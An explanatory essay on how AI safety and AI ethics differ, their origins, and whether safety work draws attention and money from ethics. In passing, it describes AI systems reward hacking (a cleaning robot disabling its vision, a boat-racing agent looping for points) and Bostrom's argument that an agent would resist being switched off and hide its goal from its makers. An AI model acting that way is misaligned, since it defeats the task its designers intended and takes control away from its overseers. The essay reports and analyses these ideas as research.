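# AI Safety and AI Ethics: Whether They Compete, and What the Rise of Safety Institutes Did to Work on Social Implications

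## What do "AI safety" and "AI ethics" mean, and where did each come from?

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and policy that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, and usually focuses on advanced systems and severe harm. Typical concerns are a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, or one that evades human oversight. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency, rights and power in how people build and use AI. Typical concerns are a hiring tool that marks down women, or a welfare office that cannot explain why its software refused a claim. Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates their formation to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

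The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant nearly the same thing until 2022, when he went on leave to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the remark exaggerated, though less so than one might wish. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, describes the difference as one of emphasis. Safety researchers study what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers study bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use.

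Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that when an AI system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the institutions and past inequities that the system reproduces. Both groups use "alignment" to mean matching AI to human values, but safety researchers treat it mainly as a problem of control, while ethics researchers first ask whose values they are. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider public argument about AI as a contest among many factions, including accelerationists, who regard excessive caution as the main danger.

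### The origins of AI safety

The idea behind much safety work came from outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Private donors paid for this early work. James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small portion funded Bostrom's institute, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders, at a time when the subject had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology.

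Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form, which rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that nearly every final goal gives a capable agent the same intermediate goals of staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its final goal intact. If its makers would object to that final goal, the agent also has reason to hide it until they can no longer interfere. A machine could therefore come into fatal conflict with people without any malice toward them. Häggström finds this persuasive but grants that nobody has proved it as one would a theorem. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses the name "AI existential safety"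 for work on risks morally at least as grave as human extinction.

In June 2016, machine-learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor, so it has to guess what is rubbish (scalable oversight). It may put a wet mop into an electrical socket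 while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or use methods it learned in the office in a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In the vase example, a designer could penalise the robot in proportion to d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world, sᵢ, and the starting state, s₀. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. A better rule compares the present state with the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing. That rule needs a definition of "nothing", however, and suddenly stopping can be dangerous when a robot is holding a heavy box. Neither rule is satisfactory, but both are precise enough to test.

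A real example followed within months at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, the paper's joint first author, had moved. He and Jack Clark trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it still outscored human players by about a fifth. Much technical safety research similarly involves training or probing a model, finding a gap between what it does and what the researchers wanted, and looking for a way to close it.

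Amodei was first troubled by failures in existing systems, so his interest in AI safety does not trace simply to Bostrom. In an interview in *Transcript* (Conn 2016), he recalled speech recognisers that handled unaccented American speakers well and accented ones terribly, and a Google photo system that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Both would now be standard examples in a course on AI ethics. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but believed that researchers should for now work on systems like those already built. Amodei and his co-authors also listed fairness and privacy, along with security and misuse, under "Related Problems in Safety".

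Many people in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its longtermist wing holds that future lives are so numerous that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Even the sober 2016 paper had links to the movement. Its acknowledgements include Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, two prominent effective altruists, and a grant to one author from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

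Some critics hold this ancestry against the safety movement. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the movement descends, through transhumanism and related ideologies, from early twentieth-century eugenics. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, builds on that claim and concludes that safety research neglects anti-Black racism because of the field's roots and goals. Häggström accepts that safety researchers and accelerationists share some ancestors, and that the heads of the leading laboratories talk about safety while racing ahead, but he dismisses the rest as "grievance archaeology". A genealogy can establish who influenced and funded whom, but it has no bearing on whether the argument about machine goals is sound. Amodei's recollection of the photo system also counts against any claim that safety research was unconcerned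 with racial harm from the beginning.

Safety researchers still have no peer-reviewed conference devoted to their subject alone. To sample safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to extend an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual authors, because the newest results often appear as preprints and blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world outside academia, researchers avoided its drawbacks but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

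*A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study on the web forum LessWrong, describes AI safety as a "one-donor field" in which government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The new public funders include safety institutes such as the UK's AISI, founded in November 2023. These are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and advise government, usually without power to regulate.

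### The origins of AI ethics

AI ethics owes more to people who studied technology in use. One source is science and technology studies, a branch of social science that treats a machine as the outcome of human choices and asks who made those choices and who lives with the results. Roytburg and Miller add critical theory and applied ethics as sources. Because of this background, the field tends to treat AI as sociotechnical, which means studying a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. A model that is accurate in the laboratory can still do harm in a police station, because officers may trust it too much or use it on the wrong people.

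*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did more than any other study to make the field visible. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they assembled a new one from portraits of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries and broke down the errors by sex and skin type together. No program was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, a gap that a single accuracy figure for all faces had concealed. Silva and Oduro trace the field to work of this kind on deployed systems, including Safiya Noble's study of search engines and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health-care algorithm.

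The characteristic methods of AI ethics include audits like *Gender Shades*, interviews, fieldwork, and research designed with affected communities. Bo and colleagues find that the last three are more established in ethics than in safety. Safety researchers also recruit people, but more often to rate a model's answers or probe it for weaknesses than to learn how it has affected them.

AI ethics had its own academic conferences early, unlike AI safety. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) both began in 2018, and *Gender Shades* appeared at the first FAccT. By July 2025, FAccT had published 942 papers and AIES 833, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, holds a conference for both communities, though few researchers publish in both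 fields. Universities and charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have funded much ethics research. Technology companies have also funded it, at some risk to its independence. For example, Gebru helped lead an ethics team at Google until a dispute over a paper on language models ended her job there in 2020.

Governments took an early interest in both agendas. The Obama White House co-sponsored Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 28 June and, on 7 July, AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium* in New York on AI's social and economic effects, where 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and health care. Social-implications work, as the term is used here, means research on how AI affects people and institutions, including its effects on discrimination, labour, privacy, the environment and the distribution of power,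 and policy based on that research. It overlaps heavily with AI ethics, but it also includes economists and lawyers who would not call themselves ethicists.

### What counts as safety work

Researchers disagree about where the boundary between the fields lies. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from a seemingly obvious definition, which it calls the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Under this definition, research on bias, misinformation and privacy is safety research, and so is most of the work that appears at FAccT.

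The two philosophers think many safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but not follow it in practice. Some use a Catastrophic Conception, which treats the field as mainly about disasters from future systems. The way they describe themselves is evidence of this. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, gave as their first reason for creating it that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. *Alignment and safety, part one*, another LessWrong post, reports that people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, though the term covers more. Company policies show a similar emphasis. Silva and Oduro note that most leading developers' safety frameworks set danger thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions.

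Others hold an Engineering Conception, in which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in bridges or aircraft, estimates how likely they are and reduces them. This conception defines AI safety by its method, so a statistical test of a model's reliability would qualify, but Bostrom's philosophical argument about machine goals would not. That exclusion seems odd, since his argument is one of the field's founding texts.

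Work on the health-care algorithm may or may not count as safety research, depending on the conception used. American hospitals used the algorithm to pick out patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest people, but they trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were, and too few of them got the extra care. Finding and repairing this fault is safety research under the Safety Conception. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it qualifies only if the researchers can also argue that its lessons carry over to dangerous future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, an analysis that traced the hazard to the cost variable and replaced it would count, but interviews with the patients who missed out probably would not.

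Yet the case also fits the 2016 definition of an accident almost perfectly. The designers had one objective in mind but specified another, just as the boat-racing game rewarded hitting targets instead of finishing the race. The case could also fall under system safety, which has for decades meant reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025, *Risk of What?*). An untreated illness is a physical harm. The study is considered a classic of ethics and not of safety, and habit seems to explain this better than any definition does.

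Even on the broadest account of safety, some questions about the algorithm would belong to ethics alone, such as whether the hospitals owed the patients compensation and who had the right to ration care by a score. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account excludes work that aims at something other than reducing harm, including justice for people already harmed, the legitimacy of those who hold power, and explanations that people deserve for their own sake.

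Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition partly because it groups together harms with the same cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, but a definition limited to catastrophe separates the two. They also raise practical objections to the Catastrophic Conception. If two teams ran the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that linked its result to future disasters would be doing safety research, which favours people who already worry about such disasters. Companies could also profess a concern for safety while resisting rules about everyday harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want the two fields to share conferences, companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders not to insist on talk of catastrophe.

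The practical argument is the weaker one. It compares a community that ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent with communities that rank them under some restriction, and the unrestricted ranking prevents more harm almost by definition. No funder has such a ranking. The two communities disagree about exactly this question of how to weigh a project on superintelligence against one on hospital software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophe work would not rank higher, while plenty of safety researchers expect that it would, and a new definition would not settle the disagreement.

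Merging the fields could also have drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which forcing them together might weaken. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find both benefits and drawbacks in the widening meaning of "safety", but do not say whether it is progress.

Measurements of the two fields also depend on how they are defined. Silva and Oduro, who sorted tens of thousands of conference papers with a language model, allowed each paper one main class and reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems. A paper on biased hospital software would count as ethics under their scheme and as safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. A review of published safety research in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly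 with extinction. This doesn't necessarily refute Häggström's description of the field, because the reviewers drew on computer-science conferences, journals and safety-engineering outlets, where engineering problems would probably dominate, and a researcher who fears extinction may well spend a career on reward hacking without mentioning extinction.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

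For years the usual shorthand was that ethics deals with near-term problems and safety with long-term ones. The White House followed the first half of this division in 2016, when its New York workshop, as listed in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, covered AI's social and economic implications "in the Near-Term". Conn watched the whole series and noticed that speakers who insisted on discussing only short-term issues went on to describe problems of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems.

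Häggström proposes dropping terms such as "long-term". They made some sense in 2020, when the most ambitious forecast available, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By June 2024, when he wrote, many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and people closer to San Francisco tended to give shorter ones. Calling something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion. The shorter estimates also weaken the tie between safety and longtermism. Häggström still accepts the argument from future generations but has grown reluctant to use it in public, since people who may die within years don't need a theory about the distant future to be concerned.

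The labels would be misleading even if those forecasts proved wrong. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, which criminals can already misuse. Ethics researchers study carbon emissions and the concentration of power, whose effects may last for generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw the contrast without referring to dates. In the papers they examined, ethics researchers mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

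## Why do some people say that safety takes attention and money from ethics?

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to catastrophic or future AI risk takes attention away from harm happening now. Newspapers, ministers, foundations and graduate students have limited space, money and time to give to AI, and the argument's proponents say that AI safety has taken a growing share. They object because the disasters that safety researchers fear are speculative, while the harms that ethics researchers study are already happening, mostly to people with little power to resist them. In their view, when politicians spend time discussing superintelligence, someone who has lost a benefit because of faulty software waits longer for redress.

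Some people who accept this conclusion still take the risk of disaster seriously. For *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he also worries about "1,000 other things", including jobs. He wants policy to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. If public panic settles on extinction, he says, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, also take long-term risks seriously but object that superintelligence gets outsized attention when highly capable models already need governing. This argument can be right even if the danger is real. Other critics add that the danger is a fantasy, a claim that becomes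 harder to defend as AI grows more capable.

AI safety has grown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants concerned with existential risk. The money paid to train people who went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. But the growth of safety does not by itself mean that ethics has lost anything.

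### When a gain for safety is a loss for ethics

Safety crowds out ethics when an increase in the money, staff or attention given to safety reduces what ethics receives. This can happen only if the total is fixed, or nearly so, and the funders or officials who divide it treat the two agendas as substitutes.

Suppose a foundation has £10 million a year for AI. It gives £2 million to safety, £4 million to ethics and £4 million to medical uses of AI. Its board then decides to spend more on safety.

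| What the board does | Total | Safety | Ethics | Medicine | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £10m | £2m | £4m | £4m | 40% |
| Keeps the budget fixed and cuts ethics | £10m | £4m | £2m | £4m | 20% |
| Keeps the budget fixed and cuts medicine | £10m | £4m | £4m | £2m | 40% |
| Enlarges the budget | £15m | £6m | £5m | £4m | 33% |

If the budget is fixed, the board must take the extra £2 million for safety from other work. It will take the money from ethics if it sees safety and ethics as two ways of doing one job, such as "making AI responsible", and thinks it need not pay for both. If it values both and cuts medicine instead, ethics keeps all its funding. If the budget grows, ethics can fall from 40 to 33 per cent of the total and still gain £1 million.

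Funding for ethics can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the interest in safety. Perhaps the board would have found the extra £5 million anyway and, without its new interest in safety, would have given ethics £7 million. In that case safety has cost ethics £2 million. Or perhaps donors gave more only because they feared catastrophe, in which case ethics is £1 million better off. The accounts would look the same either way. Anyone who alleges crowding out therefore needs evidence of what would otherwise have happened, such as minutes of the meeting at which one programme replaced another. A cut to ethics that follows a change of government may have nothing to do with safety.

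Philanthropy probably meets these conditions least well, because the two fields have mostly had different donors. A donor who wants to prevent extinction would probably not otherwise have paid for an audit of hospital software. Staff are harder to judge, because a machine-learning graduate can take only one job at a time, but few anthropologists who interview welfare claimants were ever likely to work on reward hacking. Governments are a better place to look for competition, since a minister may have only one AI unit, one budget for it and time for one bill. The budgets and staff of public bodies are also on record.

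Attention is scarce in a different way. A front page has a fixed size, but an editor who becomes interested in AI can make room by dropping a story about something else. Readers who start worrying about extinction might worry less about biased software or become more suspicious of AI in general. Researchers have tested these possibilities with survey experiments.

### The open letters of 2023

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write that the two fields appear to conflict, and that the tensions had existed for years before open letters, press coverage and social media made them conspicuous. In the first of the letters, published in late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award-winning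 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper on language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Its authors objected to the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, who said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell also said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

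On 31 March all four authors replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but complained that it steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and dealt with none of the harms already under way. The harms they named were worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted different people in the conversation, such as immigrants subject to automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

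Gebru and her three co-authors also argued that people who think of a language model as a mind begin to hold it responsible for what it produces, when responsibility should stay with the companies. This argument does not depend on attention being scarce. They called for rules that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. A safety researcher could support all of these rules, and the letter's requests overlapped with them, so the dispute was partly about the reasons for regulating.

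In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, began to warn about the dangers of AI. In *No need to wait for the future*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes" diverts attention from real ethical dangers. They listed hiring software that prefers men, misinformation that is cheap to produce, and data centres that each use an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They also wrote that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence, if that was possible at all. That forecast has held up less well than the list of harms. By November 2026 Mollick, who shares their worry about attention, was calling AI "a superhuman researcher" that had found errors in his new book and in the book's sources.

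At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) had noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were missing from the March letter. That letter would have stopped their most important projects for six months, whereas the new statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action. A law professor writing in Undark thought most signatories were sincere but that a public fixation on extinction would benefit the industry.

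In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also objected to the talk of doomsday. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology firms. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The first objection is a questionable prediction about politics, since a government that believes a product might kill everyone has an obvious reason to regulate it. Governments could also do both, racing their rivals while restraining companies at home.

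Price and Connelly (2023) replied the following month in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought the editorial was a serious failure of judgement, because an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong, and they could find no sign that it had. The world would lose some time and money by worrying about extinction needlessly, but it could lose everything by dismissing a real danger. This is a good reason to give the danger some attention. But it does not establish how much, and delay is certain to harm a person wrongly refused a benefit.

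*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August article in *TIME* by the safety researchers Brauner and Chan, argued that the danger of extinction was no reason to stop discussing present harms, and that work on today's problems could help prevent the worst ones. If that is correct, a funder who cares about extinction has a reason to pay for some ethics research too. The two agendas would then be at least partly complementary, and the second condition for crowding out would not hold.

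### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind safety

The reply of 31 March called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expanded this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that look forward to a future transformed by technology. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and argue that the movements inherited discriminatory attitudes. They also argue that the movements' picture of utopia explains why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task, as a goal that needs no justification.

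Critics think longtermism neglects present harms because of how it calculates expected benefits. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people, and a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected benefit would be a million lives. Hardly any project to repair a welfare system could compete, even if it were certain to work. Nobody can measure the size of the future population or the reduction in risk, but someone who accepts these numbers will keep choosing safety no matter how many people are suffering now.

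Gebru and Torres put the advocates of safety and the advocates of speed in the same camp, since both expect general AI and disagree mainly about how to reach it. If they are right, money for safety not only competes with ethics but also makes a harmful project look responsible. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined use. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because its intended use lets them specify what would count as failure. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

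The engineering argument is more persuasive because it doesn't need the history of eugenics. It also brings Gebru and Torres close to some of the people they criticise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, also want nobody to build such a system. The two pairs disagree about whether the system would be powerful or merely unreliable. The longtermist calculations matter little to anyone who expects a disaster within years.

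### Whether talk of danger serves the companies

A related claim is that AI companies talk about extinction because it is profitable. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with American cigarette makers, who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, directing attention away from present harm and towards a future catastrophe. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which covered issues such as discrimination and deepfakes and threatened the companies' profits. In his account, talk of extinction made those issues seem minor and gave the impression that only the makers of AI could control it.

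His evidence is mostly about timing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also mention her speech, and add that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. These events show that safety gained political standing in Brussels. It is much less clear that ethics lost as a result, because the Act still included rules on software for hiring, policing and welfare when the EU adopted it in 2024.

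Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry, despite its experience of catastrophe, always played down its risks. He takes this as a sign that the AI companies' strategy is new. It could equally suggest that telling people your product may kill them is a bad way to avoid regulation, and that those who say it believe it. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting like the one in 1953. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

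The suspicion returned in September 2026, after a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives' motives, such talk is a convenient way to avoid known harms, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. That opposition also complicates the distraction argument, because it evidently formed despite three years of warnings about extinction.

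*We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) blames journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best about its dangers, and says that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses the leading firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, the economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. It also comes from the political right. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made it against Anthropic in October 2025.

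The fullest reply is the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which distinguishes three theories of why AI companies warn that AI is dangerous. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since a machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work. The second is that they distract the public from plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is regulatory capture. Alexander calls all three clearly false, and begins his case with the views of people who have no company to promote. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

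Other experts gave up money or position to issue the warning. Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not. If the warnings were commercially motivated, we would expect them to come from LeCun instead.

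Alexander also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei discussed at length with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

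This evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear, but it is weaker against the other charges. Gebru and colleagues had already said that academics in AI depend heavily on Silicon Valley for money, so the people in the survey may be less independent than they look. A company can also sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts its competitors most, and the way to find out whether it does is to read the laws it supports. On the advertising charge, Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings.

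Most importantly, the distraction argument doesn't depend on whether warnings about AI are sincere. A sincere warning takes up as much of a front page as a cynical one, so safety could crowd out ethics without anyone planning it. Alexander's evidence about motives therefore can't show whether this happens.

### The opposite complaint, that ethics dilutes safety

Some safety advocates think that they are the ones losing ground. By early 2024, officials and companies were using "AI safety" for everything from extinction to biased loan decisions. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use it fairly, because different problems need different thinking. Yudkowsky said that most bias researchers had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed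 that they were broadening the term to kill efforts to reduce that risk. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, more mildly suggested that people who mean deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

The wider definition also raised a political worry. Google's image generator had just drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were mocking "woke AI". Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that the definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as bioweapons. If voters came to see all of safety as a left-wing cause, the work on weapons could lose support too. Albergotti agrees, noting that nobody asks the American workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain the unemployed and cut carbon emissions.

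Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti a different account. She said academics and the trust-and-safety teams of technology companies had always used "safety" broadly, and the British government narrowed the word in 2023 to technical questions about future systems. American policy covered fraud against the elderly, the mental health of young people and the surveillance of workers, all subjects with some support in both parties. Nelson and Yudkowsky may both be right about the people they have in mind, since company staff who removed abusive posts and researchers who debated superintelligence online used the same word for years without much contact. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term with "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently.

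Yudkowsky's complaint rests on the same assumptions as the one he is answering. It assumes that the word "safety" attracts a fixed amount of goodwill and money, which officials may direct to work on bias instead of extinction. It therefore depends on the same two conditions and needs evidence too. Using the word more broadly might have brought safety new allies and more goodwill and money overall, which is roughly what Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope for when they argue for a broad definition.

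### The factions in late 2026

By 2026 the quarrel no longer had two clear sides. In 2023 Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the whole argument into three camps and described the one that feared extinction as the loudest. McQue's September 2026 guide for the American broadcaster NPR covers a wider range. The picture at the top shows Gebru, Amodei, Hinton, Sacks, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. Several of them are hard to place under "safety" or "ethics". Amodei and Hinton both warn of catastrophe, but Amodei runs a company that builds the technology and Hinton resigned from one. Sacks and Gebru agree on little except their distrust of Anthropic's warnings.

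AI has also brought together people who are usually political opponents. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told the Inquirer that Bannon, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing".

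Some writers on the left now make fear of catastrophe and criticism of corporate power part of the same argument. On the day Lennard's article came out, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies should have so much power over the human future. Distrust of the industry has also spread to people who want to stop it for safety reasons. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, says that effective altruism, the movement behind much safety research, has grown too close to the companies to oppose them.

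In 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter told readers to stop dwelling on imagined catastrophes. In *AI's existential crisis*, published in October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public, which pays for AI and sustains it, should not settle for the prospect of a richer economy from companies that call their own products an existential risk. They now treat these warnings as a reason to ask more of the companies, rather than as something that competes with ethics for attention.

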